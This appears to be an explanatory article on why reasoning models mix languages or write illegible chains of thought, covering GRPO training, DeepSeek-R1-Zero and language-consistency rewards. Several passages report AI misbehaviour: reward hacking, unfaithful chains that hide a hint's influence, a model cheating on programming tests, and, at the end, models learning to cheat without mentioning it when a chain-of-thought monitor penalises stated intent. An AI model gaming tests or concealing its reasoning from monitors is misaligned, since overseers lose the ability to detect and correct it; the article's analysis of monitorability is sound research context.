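# Language mixing and nonstandard prose in the chains of thought of reasoning models

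## What is a chain of thought, and how does reward training shape it?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Most chains of thought are plain, rambling prose in the language of the question. Some switch languages partway through or fill up with words that seem out of place, though the answer that follows can still be ordinary.

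*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a model is asked how many of the first hundred positive integers are divisible by 3, 4 and 5. The chain of thought starts in English and calculates that the least common multiple is 60. The next line opens with 接下来 ("next") and continues in Chinese, listing the multiples of 60 and rejecting the second, 120, because it is over 100. The chain then returns to English ("So yes, only 60"), and the answer is one normal English sentence with the right number.

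The other case comes from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, during a safety test by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research. One passage of its chain of thought reads, "But we may produce disclaim disclaim vantage. Now lighten disclaim overshadow overshadow intangible." The words are all English, but an outsider can't make sense of the passage. Jose (2025) reprints it in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, alongside his own tests of other models. Four of those models, from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, produced illegible reasoning that was always followed by legible text.

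### The stages of training

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The same term can take more tokens in one language than in another. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) examined an Alibaba model for which "undefined" is one token and each of its two usual Chinese equivalents is two. At each step, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

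One such run can hold only so much reasoning, so written steps help. The essay *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* compares the text a model has already written to scratch paper. Someone who multiplies 8,734 by 6,892 in their head soon loses track, but once they write down 17,468 (the product of 8,734 and 2), they no longer have to remember it.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token over a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives but may not do so usefully. DeepSeek's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that these came from web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English. Li and colleagues set aside their results for DeepSeek-V3-Base because it tended to ramble and often failed to stop.

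Supervised fine-tuning usually comes next. Developers collect prompts with good example responses and adjust the model to make each token of those responses more probable. Many then add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model, trained to predict which responses people prefer, scores the output. The result is an instructed model, the kind that replies in a chat. Both steps favour readable text, if only because people chose the examples and compared the responses. Li and colleagues point out that the examples are also mostly in one language.

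Outcome-based reinforcement learning trains a model on responses it writes itself, and a program checks the result of each one. For math problems, DeepSeek-AI compared the final answer with a reference answer and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming contest problems, it ran the code against test cases. DeepSeek-AI trained an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, this way directly from the base model, without supervised fine-tuning first.

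### Group Relative Policy Optimization

The program's verdict has to become a change in the model's token probabilities. DeepSeek's method for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second model of about the same size to estimate how well a response is going at each token. GRPO drops that model and compares responses with one another:

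1. The model writes a group of answers to one question. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero the group had 16 answers.
2. A program gives each answer a reward.
3. The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage: advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. The update applies that one number to every token of the answer. A positive advantage makes each token more probable in its context, a negative one less probable.

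Take 16 answers of which 8 are correct. The mean reward is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is 0.5 as well. A correct answer gets (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. (The round numbers assume division by 16 in the standard deviation. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the convention, and with division by 15 the values come to about ±0.97.)

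The advantages change considerably when most answers in the group get the same reward. If only one answer in 16 is correct, the mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation about 0.24, so each token of the correct answer gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each token of the wrong ones about −0.26. If all 16 are correct, or none is, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the reward. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions whose answers vary little in reward, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists as a bias of the method. Removing the division also has a drawback, since a rare success on a hard question then counts for less.

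The last of the four steps matters most for the style of the text. If a correct answer contains a decisive piece of algebra, a false start and a stray Chinese phrase, all three get the same +1. *DeepSeekMath* also tried process supervision, in which a model scores each reasoning step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from that token onward. DeepSeek-AI avoided model-based scoring for DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning tasks because it had seen that such scoring was prone to reward hacking, where a model finds ways to score well without doing the task.

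GRPO also subtracts a penalty that grows as the model's token probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually a frozen earlier copy of itself. This KL penalty uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The coefficient that sets its strength was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

### What such a reward leaves open

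This calculation does not depend on whether a person can read the chain. If the Chinese lines in the divisibility example were replaced with English ones, or with nonsense, the reward would still be 1 as long as the final answer was right. DeepSeek-R1-Zero also had an equally weighted reward for putting the reasoning between a pair of tags, but that reward concerns only layout. Once all 16 answers comply, it raises every reward by the same amount and has no effect on the advantage. DeepSeek-AI deliberately left the reasoning unconstrained because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

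The remaining influences toward ordinary prose are the starting model, which learned from human text, and the KL penalty, which keeps the trained model close to a reference model. This constraint can be loose. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the reference changed along with the model being trained. Some recent work still uses the penalty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes it in its statement of GRPO, while *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) leaves it out. Even a strong penalty only preserves the reference model's habits, including any language mixing.

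This does not in itself push the model towards strange text. In the earlier group of 8 correct and 8 wrong answers, if a Chinese phrase turns up in four of each, the four pushes of +1 and four of −1 roughly cancel. If it turns up in five correct answers and three wrong ones, the net push is +2 and the phrase becomes more common, whether it helped with the problem or merely happened to be there. A reward that doesn't score the wording allows drift, but whether drift occurs depends on which habits go together with correct answers, and on chance.

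The program has to find the final answer and compare it with the correct one, but it doesn't check the chain of thought. Wang and colleagues offer this as the reason models mix languages in the chain yet tend to answer in the language of the question. This seems to explain the answer's format but not fully its language, since 60 is the same number in a Chinese sentence. Other training probably contributes too. When DeepSeek-AI later trained DeepSeek-R1, the successor to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, it rewarded helpfulness based only on the final summary, not the reasoning before it.

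### Three kinds of departure from ordinary prose

Reports of "weird" chains of thought tend to run together things that need different evidence.

Language mixing occurs when a single chain uses more than one human language. The switch can last a whole passage, as in the divisibility example, or only one word. Li and colleagues quote a Chinese sentence about dividing by zero that ends in the English word "undefined". They do not count formulas and code as language mixing, since speakers of any language write them the same way. A bilingual reader can follow a mixed chain, and anyone else can have it translated. Mixing is easy to measure because a simple program can tell Chinese characters from Latin letters.

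Odd use of ordinary words is harder to pin down. The words in the o3 fragment are all in the dictionary, but their frequency, placement and perhaps meaning are unusual. Some may have acquired a fairly stable private meaning. Jose notes that "watchers" refers to human overseers in other o3 chains, so a line that looks like noise could still alert a reader who knew the usage. Detecting this requires comparing word counts with those in normal text and checking how the words are used across many contexts. The cause may also differ from case to case. In a discussion under the essay *the unintelligibility is ours*, a commenter who writes as one of the researchers on the o3 study attributes the repeated words ("disclaim disclaim") mostly to safety training that came after the training on correct answers, but says that the earlier training did change what words meant.

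In the extreme case, the text is unreadable, and neither a person nor another model can interpret it. Jose shows DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought gradually becoming unreadable on a question about how many products a chemical reaction can form. The chain starts in normal English. Later it contains "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D from C2", where a composer's name appears in the middle of a chemical term but a reader can still just about work out the meaning. Near the end it reads "fates takeoffwhetherdenumg products, thus answer a 2". Jose's automated grader gives higher scores to less legible text, and the chain's score rises from 1 to 8, though it still ends with a boxed final answer of 2.

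The categories overlap, and that last chain also contains a Vietnamese word. But merging the categories distorts the measurements. A reader who tried to reproduce the results commented on Jose's post that different grader models gave inconsistent scores and might be marking down Chinese words that made sense in context. If so, the scale counts some language mixing as illegibility.

### Legibility and faithfulness

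Legibility is how well a reader can understand a chain of thought. Faithfulness is whether the chain reflects what the model computed to reach its answer. A chain can have either property without the other.

A chain of thought can be legible but unfaithful, meaning that it misrepresents how the model reached its answer. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* summarises experiments by Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) in which the question included a hint, for instance that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. The hint swayed the model, but the model gave a different justification in its chain, in clear English. Lanham and colleagues (2023) damaged chains partway through by adding mistakes or cutting steps. The models sometimes reached the right answer anyway, and in those cases the visible steps cannot have produced it. These indirect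 tests can show that a chain leaves something out, but no available method compares a whole chain with the whole computation behind it.

Conversely, a chain could in principle be faithful but illegible, though this is very hard to demonstrate. An unreadable passage might contain real intermediate results or just padding between the tokens that matter, and reading it does not show which. Language mixing is a milder form of this problem. The Chinese lines in the divisibility example are no less likely to be faithful than the English ones around them, but a reader who doesn't know Chinese cannot check them.

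A chain of thought can help catch misbehaviour without being fully faithful, as long as signs of the misbehaviour show up in the text. Researchers call this property monitorability. The same essay reports a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues of a model that cheated on programming tasks. Checking the code alone caught about 60% of the model's most common tricks, while checking the chain of thought as well caught 95%. Results like these are why readability matters to people who work on safety, and why attempts to restore it need care. Jose warns that many ways of training for legible chains could also make the chains look good in other respects without changing what the model is doing to match.

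## What happened to language in DeepSeek-R1-Zero?

Developers fine-tune most reasoning models on example responses before starting reinforcement learning, so it is hard to say which stage produced a strange turn of phrase. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is an exception because it skipped that fine-tuning, and DeepSeek-AI published most of the model's settings.

### The training run

Each question came inside a short English template that asked for a reasoning process and then an answer. DeepSeek-AI kept the template bare to see how the model would develop without hints such as an instruction to reflect. The template didn't specify a language for the reasoning.

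The training questions were all in Chinese or English, according to the supplement to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the version published in *Nature*. They included about 26,000 math questions, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems, as well as programming tasks. The expected answer was always a number, a formula, an option or a piece of code. DeepSeek-AI left out mathematical proofs because a program can't easily tell whether a proof is right, so the program that checked answers never had to check prose.

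DeepSeek-AI kept updating the reference model for the KL penalty because a model can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and a fixed reference would have limited what it could explore. In the last 400 of the 10,400 steps, the penalty compared the model with a copy that had already trained for 10,000 steps and had any habit of mixing languages that the model had picked up by then.

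Training raised the model's average accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. (The first version of *DeepSeek-R1*, from January 2025, gave the final figure as 71.0%.) Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. The chains of thought also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, so there were more places where the model could switch languages.

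### What DeepSeek-AI reports about the language

DeepSeek-AI reports that R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a single response and that its output was hard to read. It doesn't report how often R1-Zero mixed languages or when in the training run this began.

"Poor readability" may also mean less than it seems to. DeepSeek-AI gives two examples of text unsuitable for readers when explaining why it prepared new data for the next model: responses that mix languages and responses without formatting that makes the answer stand out. Neither is unreadable in the way Jose's chemistry example is, where the wording itself became incoherent. Jose's legibility scores are better evidence of whether the model's text became unreadable in that way. One passage that DeepSeek-AI prints from partway through the training is in plain, if slightly odd, English: "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can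 flag here."

### What outside tests found

To measure language mixing, Li and colleagues gave several models the 500 problems in MATH500, a standard mathematics test, in both Chinese and English, and counted switches between the two languages.

| Model | Chinese questions with a switch | Switches per Chinese question | Tokens not in Chinese (Chinese questions) | English questions with a switch |
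|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (instructed model, same base) | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% | 0.0% |

On Chinese questions, DeepSeek-R1 switched languages in a much larger share of its responses than either R1-Zero or the ordinary chat model built on the same base, and it made many more switches per question. It never switched on English questions. R1-Zero switched in a slightly larger share of its responses to Chinese questions than the chat model did, but made fewer switches per question. These numbers fit poorly with the usual account, in which R1-Zero mixed languages and R1 fixed the problem.

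The two reasoning models also seem to mix languages differently. Among responses with any switch, R1-Zero averaged about 2 switches and R1 about 16, calculated by dividing the switches per question by the share of questions with any switch. Yet R1-Zero wrote a larger share of its text in the other language. This would fit R1-Zero switching once and staying in the other language for a while, and R1 inserting many short English phrases. A few extreme responses could be skewing these averages, so the contrast is only suggestive.

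Li and colleagues acknowledge that their result contradicts DeepSeek-AI's account, and suggest that this may be because they used greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most probable next token instead of drawing one at random. A Chinese word with a 5% chance of coming next in an English sentence will never appear if an English word is more likely. DeepSeek-AI drew tokens at the model's own probabilities (a "temperature" of 1.0) when it collected R1-Zero's responses for later use, so it would have seen rare switches too. DeepSeek-AI also warns that greedy decoding makes long reasoning more repetitive and the results less stable from one checkpoint to the next.

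Greedy decoding may well explain a low rate for R1-Zero. It's a weaker explanation of the gap between the two models, since Li and colleagues tested R1 the same way. It would explain the gap only if R1-Zero's language switches were mostly unlikely tokens and R1's were mostly likely ones. That is possible, but showing it would require a test with random sampling.

ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a benchmark of novel puzzles called ARC-AGI-1, also saw few problems with R1-Zero's text. Its *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) reports "little to no evidence of incoherence" on those puzzles, although it acknowledges that other users had confirmed DeepSeek-AI's description. It concludes that a model doesn't need human examples to reason legibly in areas where answers are easy to check. The support for this conclusion is weak, because it is an impression from one benchmark, with no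 count of language switches and no description of how anyone read the chains. A chain can also change language and remain coherent, so finding little incoherence doesn't rule out language mixing.

R1-Zero almost certainly mixed languages, since its developer reports the problem and had to deal with it. How often it did so is uncertain, and probably depends a good deal on the language of the question and the sampling method.

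### DeepSeek-AI's explanation

The main text of DeepSeek-AI's revised paper attributes the mixing to the base model's training on several languages, chiefly English and Chinese. The supplement says only that the mostly Chinese and English data "might be the cause" of mixing when there is no reward for consistent language. Retellings tend to omit this hedge. For example, Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* states as fact that training on both languages led to mixed outputs.

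The hedged wording is better. A corpus in two languages explains why those two appear, since a model that had never seen Chinese could hardly switch into it, but later training affects how much the model mixes them. DeepSeek-V3 comes from the same corpus and, in the table above, wrote almost everything in the language of the question. Separating the two effects would require repeating the run with a base model trained on one language, or tracking the rate of mixing over the 10,400 steps, and DeepSeek-AI reports neither.

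The corpus also doesn't explain the direction of the switches. In the tests by Li and colleagues, R1-Zero moved from Chinese into English but never the other way. The English template may have contributed during training, because it put English instructions around even Chinese questions. This is a guess, and DeepSeek-AI doesn't discuss it.

### Early reports from other models

Alibaba's Qwen team reported language mixing before DeepSeek-AI did. In November 2024, two months before the R1 paper, Qwen released an experimental reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview. The first known limitation it listed was that the model may mix languages or switch between them unexpectedly. Li and colleagues later found a switch in 77.4% of the model's responses to Chinese questions, a far higher rate than for either DeepSeek model. Qwen lists an instruction-tuned model as QwQ's starting point, so heavy mixing can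 also occur in models that have had supervised fine-tuning, which DeepSeek-AI skipped for R1-Zero.

In January 2025, users of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 began posting screenshots of it "thinking" in Chinese. One said their conversation, which was more than five messages long, had contained no Chinese. TechSpot also describes switches into Persian, with the final answer still in English. Gizmodo's *Why Does ChatGPT’s Algorithm ‘Think’ in Chinese?* reports that OpenAI didn't immediately explain the behaviour when asked.

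Others offered guesses. Ted Xiao, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suspected that AI companies were buying expert reasoning data from suppliers in China. Tiezhen Wang, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, compared the model to himself, saying he prefers to do arithmetic in Chinese, where every digit is one syllable. Luca Soldaini of the Allen Institute for AI told reporters that outsiders could not back up such observations because the models are so opaque.

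Another problem with the o1 reports is that users don't see the raw chain of thought. Willison points out in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* that they see a more readable summary produced by a separate mechanism. The Chinese on the screen could have come from the chain itself or have entered during summarising. The reports are therefore good evidence that something in OpenAI's system switched languages, but they don't reliably show how often o1's own reasoning did.

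### How DeepSeek-AI made R1 readable

For DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-AI began with supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand long chains of thought, which it calls cold-start data. Much of this came from R1-Zero, after heavy editing. The *Nature* supplement describes the work in some detail:

1. DeepSeek-AI collected thousands of varied reasoning questions and sampled several responses to each from R1-Zero.
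2. It kept only responses with a correct final answer and a readable format. Automatic rules screened out repetition and mixed language.
3. It had DeepSeek-V3 polish what remained, with the instruction to "Translate the thinking process to the same language as the question."
4. R1-Zero gave only a bare answer after its reasoning, so DeepSeek-V3 also wrote a short worked solution, again in the question's language and without adding new steps.
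5. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style. A language model then imitated those examples to rewrite more, and people checked all of its output.

The supplement doesn't make clear how the human rewriting fitted in with the translation. It's also a little surprising that chains still needed translating after a filter for mixed language. Perhaps the filter missed some cases, or some chains were entirely in the wrong language and so contained no mixture to detect.

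*DeepSeek-R1* reports that when DeepSeek-AI applied reinforcement learning to the fine-tuned model, its chains of thought "often" mixed languages, especially when the training questions involved more than one. This happened even though the model had just learned from examples chosen and edited to avoid mixing. A few thousand examples may have been too few to override the base model's habits, or the reward for correct answers may have actively favoured mixing. DeepSeek-AI responded by adding a reward for keeping the reasoning in the target language.

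DeepSeek-AI then sampled new responses from the model trained with this reinforcement learning and found them "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read", despite the extra reward. In a second round of filtering, it discarded chains with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code and kept only correct responses, which left about 600,000 reasoning samples. It added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, such as writing and factual questions.

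It then went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base and fine-tuned it on the whole collection. R1 therefore learned from the text of R1-Zero and of the model that produced the 600,000 samples, without inheriting either model's parameters. Programs, people and another model had selected and edited that text first. One more stage of reinforcement learning, partly on human preferences, completed R1. Some mixing remained, as the 27.1% in the table shows.

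The editing also made R1 write "I" more often, whereas R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. One of the published training examples, a chain of thought on a math problem, includes the line "Hmm, okay, let me break this down." DeepSeek-AI says it wanted this style for product reasons, because users find first-person reasoning more intuitive and engaging. It attributes the vivid style mainly to "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" rather than to any human-like intelligence the model acquired by itself, and warns that the style may lead users to trust the model more than they should. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the *Nature* paper, told Science News that people have read too much humanity into the outputs of such models. He also doubts that the reasoning text corresponds to a step-by-step solution.

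R1's readable prose is therefore weak evidence about how rewarding correct answers affects language, and R1-Zero's output is better evidence. The editing may also have lost something useful. DeepSeek-AI acknowledges that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential beyond what human habits of thought allow, and a translated or rewritten chain is no longer the text from which R1-Zero reached its answer.

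## How does a language-consistency reward work, and what does it cost?

To keep R1's chain of thought in one language, DeepSeek-AI added a reward that *DeepSeek-R1* defines as a fraction:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain

If a 1,000-word chain of thought for an English question contains 50 Chinese words, its language-consistency reward is 0.95. DeepSeek-AI added this reward directly to the other rewards for both reasoning and general questions.

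A correct answer is worth 1, so writing the whole chain in the wrong language lowers the reward as much as getting the answer wrong. Light mixing lowers it much less. If writing 5% of the words in Chinese raises the chance of a correct answer by more than five percentage points, it increases the expected reward.

### Two groups of four answers

GRPO turns these totals into advantages by comparing answers to the same question with each other. The table shows this calculation for two groups of four answers. It leaves out the layout reward, which is the same for every answer that follows the template.

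| Group | Correct? | Consistency | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | Yes | 1.00 | 2.00 | +1 |
| | Yes | 1.00 | 2.00 | +1 |
| | Yes | 0.90 | 1.90 | −1 |
| | Yes | 0.90 | 1.90 | −1 |
| Two wrong | Yes | 1.00 | 2.00 | +1.09 |
| | Yes | 0.90 | 1.90 | +0.90 |
| | No | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.90 |
| | No | 0.90 | 0.90 | −1.09 |

In the first group, the mean is 1.95 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the gap of 0.10 alone determines the advantages, which are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Without the language reward, all four would be zero. The size of the gap hardly matters, since consistencies of 1.00, 1.00, 0.99 and 0.99 would give the same advantages.

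In the second group, the mean reward is 1.45 and the standard deviation is about 0.50. The correct answer with mixed language still gets an advantage of +0.90, so the update makes its tokens more probable, including the foreign ones. If both correct chains had mixed languages and neither wrong one had, the rewards would have been 1.90, 1.90, 1.00 and 1.00, and the advantages would have been the same as with no language reward.

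The language reward therefore has the most influence on questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. When every answer to a question is wrong, the reward still makes the answers in the target language more likely. As the model improves, it gets more questions right every time, so the language reward makes up a larger share of its training signal.

This depends on dividing by the standard deviation, which DeepSeek later stopped doing. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) only subtracts the group mean. With the same rewards, the first group would get advantages of ±0.05, and the second +0.55, +0.45, −0.45 and −0.55. A small amount of mixing then has a small effect in both groups.

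### The ablation

To find out the reward's drawbacks, DeepSeek-AI ran an ablation in which it trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with the reward and again without it. DeepSeek-AI had made this model by fine-tuning an Alibaba math model with about 7 billion parameters on examples from R1's training pipeline.

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports that language consistency gradually declined over training without the language reward but stayed stable with it. Scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, were about the same in both runs, while scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, were slightly lower with the reward.

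The decline in consistency was limited. DeepSeek-AI plots consistency over about 5,000 steps on a scale from 0.86 to 1.00, so even the model without the reward kept roughly 86% or more of its words in the target language. This average could reflect a few foreign words in every chain or long foreign passages in a few chains.

The small loss in coding is also hard to interpret. The supplement plots one curve for each condition without an error range, so some of the gap could be chance. If the loss is real, it has at least three possible causes. Mixing languages may have helped the model with code. Training for language consistency may have displaced updates that would have improved its programming. Or the word count may have penalised legitimate English, because a chain of thought about a program needs English keywords and variable names even when the question is in Chinese. The last explanation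 would fit a loss that appears in coding but not in mathematics, but it is a guess, because the published formula doesn't specify how to count code.

*DeepSeek-R1* cites the ablation as showing "a slight degradation in the model's performance", but that result comes from a 7B model, whereas R1 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. A larger model might lose less because it is more fluent in each language, or more if it makes better use of mixing. The 7B model had also learned from chains that DeepSeek-AI had already filtered for mixed language, so its mixing may have been unusually mild. The ablation is therefore good evidence that the reward keeps a chain in one language, but weak evidence of how much the reward reduced R1's performance.

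### Magistral's classifier

Mistral, a French AI company, had the same problem when it trained its first reasoning models. *Magistral* (2025) reports that in early experiments without language constraints, outputs frequently mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. Mistral found these outputs coherent but undesirable for users.

Its solution used a classifier, a small program that identifies the language of a text:

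1. Mistral translated 10% of its English training problems into French, Spanish, Italian, German, Chinese and Russian.
2. For each response, it removed code and mathematical notation from the problem, the chain of thought and the answer.
3. It ran the classifier on each of the three.
4. If all three were in the same language, the response earned an extra 0.1. A correct answer earned 0.9, and following the required layout earned 0.1.

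The reward covers the final answer as well as the chain, and is given either in full or not at all. A classifier usually picks the most likely language for a whole text, so a few English words in a long French chain probably wouldn't affect the reward, whereas each one would lower DeepSeek's fraction. Once a chain has enough English to lose the reward, adding more has no further effect on it.

Mistral reports that this was enough to make the model follow the user's language with minimal switching while maintaining performance on reasoning tasks. The model could also reason in languages outside the translated set. The reward doesn't fully explain these results, because Mistral also used the system prompt (standing instructions that come before each question) to instruct the model to write its thoughts in the language of the task. The KL penalty played no part, since Mistral had removed it.

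### M-Thinker's strict rule

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Natively*, tested a bonus like Mistral's on smaller models and found it much less reliable. They also proposed a stricter method called M-Thinker. They were concerned with models that receive a question in Korean or Thai and reason entirely in English, whereas DeepSeek-AI was dealing with languages mixed within a single chain of thought.

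M-Thinker runs a language detector on the chain and the answer. If the detector finds the wrong language or more than one language in either, the response gets a reward of −1, even if the answer is correct. If the language is right, a wrong answer gets 0 and a correct answer gets between 1 and 2, depending on how well its reasoning matches the model's own reasoning on the English version of the question. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, judges the match by comparing intermediate results.

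Zhang and colleagues trained on questions in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai, then tested on 374 math problems in those languages and five others. The table gives averages over all ten languages for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek-AI also used in its ablation.

| Training | Consistent language | Correct answer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.6% | 58.6% | 18.0% |
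| Reward for correct answers only | 18.2% | 65.4% | 12.3% |
| Small language bonus, as in Magistral | 75.1% | 58.6% | 45.0% |
| M-Thinker, first round | 96.9% | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| M-Thinker, second round | 95.5% | 65.0% | 63.3% |

Rewarding only correct answers gave the highest accuracy, but the model's consistency fell to zero in every language except English and Chinese because it had learned to answer in English. The first round of M-Thinker, trained on the same data, was 6.6 points less accurate. The loss was about 5 points for French and 13 for Korean.

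The second round nearly closed the gap. However, the comparison favours M-Thinker because it had two rounds of reinforcement learning and the other model had only one. A second round of accuracy-only training might have improved the other model too.

Accuracy fell more for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It averaged 50.0% when rewarded only for correct answers. Adding the strict language rule reduced this to 35.8%, and then adding the comparison with English reasoning raised it to 39.9%. Zhang and colleagues also cite work by Park and colleagues (2025) in which a language reward came with a large drop in accuracy.

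These losses are far larger than the slight one in DeepSeek-AI's ablation, but that ablation used AIME and LiveCodeBench, which are in English, one of the model's strongest languages. There, the model only had to avoid foreign words to earn the reward. M-Thinker's reward required its model to do mathematics in languages where it was weaker. How much a language reward lowers performance therefore depends heavily on the language it requires.

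The small bonus worked unevenly. The 7B model became 99.5% consistent in French but ended at 0% in Korean. The 1.5B model averaged 23.7% across the five training languages before reinforcement learning and fell to 0% in all five. The size of the bonus is one likely reason. With a reward of 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for language consistency, switching to English raises a model's average reward whenever it improves the chance of a correct answer by more than about 11 percentage points (0.1 divided by 0.9). Under M-Thinker's rule, switching can't raise the reward, because even a correct answer in English scores below a wrong one in Korean.

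For Korean, the model's behavior before reinforcement learning probably mattered as well. The 7B model initially kept to Korean in only 0.6% of its responses to Korean questions, so there were few Korean chains to reward. Magistral may have succeeded with the same small bonus because it started from a stronger multilingual model.

### DeepSeek's later models

DeepSeek was still using a language-consistency reward at the end of 2025. *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists it alongside rewards for correct results and a penalty for length. The language reward applies to reasoning tasks and to agent tasks, in which the model uses tools such as a search engine. The paper doesn't give the weight of each term.

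*DeepSeek-V3.2* also describes a change to sampling that helps keep the language consistent. Top-p sampling draws each token from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total. A Chinese word with a 1% chance of appearing in an English sentence will usually be left out of that set. If it is never sampled, it can't receive a positive advantage for appearing in a correct answer.

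The update normally covers the whole vocabulary, including tokens excluded during sampling, and this mismatch can destabilise training. DeepSeek therefore saves each short list and reuses it during the update. It reports that this combination "effectively preserves language consistency" but gives no figures. The method prevents rare switches without penalising them, but it would do much less against a switch that already has a high probability.

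*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) doesn't mention a language reward in its account of post-training. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, using an adapted version of the V3.2 pipeline. V3.2 had used its language reward in the mixed stage of reinforcement learning that followed. For V4, DeepSeek replaced that stage with on-policy distillation, in which the new model writes a response and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards those of the specialists.

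Distillation can pass on a language habit without a separate reward. If the mathematics specialist gives Chinese words a very low probability in the middle of an English chain, the new model learns to do so too. A specialist that mixes languages would pass that on too. Each specialist had reward signals suited to its area, which may have included a language reward, but *DeepSeek-V4* doesn't specify them.

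### What a word count misses

Counting words by language requires a rule for formulas, code and names, which belong to no particular language. If they count as English, a Chinese chain of thought loses reward for mentioning Euler or a Python function. Mistral removes code and notation before checking the language, which solves most of the problem but still leaves names.

The count also depends on how a program divides text into words. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a program could count the five characters of 最小公倍数 ("least common multiple") as one word or several. In a mostly English chain, that choice changes how much the phrase lowers the reward.

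Scoring by fraction also rewards padding, because the model can raise its score by writing more English without removing any Chinese. Ten Chinese words in an English chain of 200 words give a score of 0.95, but the same ten in a chain of 1,000 words give 0.99. A length penalty discourages this, although the one in DeepSeek-V3.2 may have had another purpose.

Language detectors can miss mixing. Zhang and colleagues had people check for mixing in responses to 20 questions in each of the ten languages. These readers found it in 29% of the 1.5B model's responses and 7% of the 7B model's. In the five training languages, the detector had rated the 1.5B model 99.5% consistent, but the readers found mixing in an average of 31% of its responses. In Thai, they found it in 55%.

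Zhang and colleagues conclude that the detector is generally robust enough to guide training. That seems fair for the larger model but generous for the smaller one. The sample is small, but the gap is too wide for sample size alone to explain. The gap also means that a consistency score can overstate how well training worked if it comes from the same detector used in training.

None of these rewards addresses the other two kinds of strange text, so a chain can stay in English and still be incomprehensible. The o3 passage with "disclaim disclaim vantage" consists entirely of English words, so DeepSeek's formula would give it a perfect score of 1.00. Semantic drift wouldn't lower the score either, because a word that takes on a private meaning keeps its spelling. Unreadable strings might lower it if the program failed to recognise them as words, but a random series of dictionary words would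 not.

### Rewarding the look of reasoning

The main safety objection is that if training rewards how reasoning looks, the text may stop reflecting the computation that produces the answer. Training on correct answers changes the chain of thought only through its effect on the result, so it tends to preserve chains that help. A reward for wording applies whether or not the words help the model reach the answer. The model could learn to write acceptable English while reaching its answer some other way, which would make the chain easier to read but less informative.

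The usual reply is that a language reward doesn't penalise any content. A model that plans to cheat on a programming test can write out the plan in English and still score 1.00. One way to tell a safe reward from a risky one is to ask whether a chain could earn the full reward while describing the work that produces the answer. With a language reward, a translation of the original chain nearly always does both.

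Penalizing bad intentions in the chain can train a model to hide them. Suppose a monitor lowers the reward whenever the chain mentions cheating, but cheating still passes the programming test. A model that cheats then gets the full reward only if its chain doesn't mention the cheating. Models trained under such penalties have learned to cheat without mentioning it.

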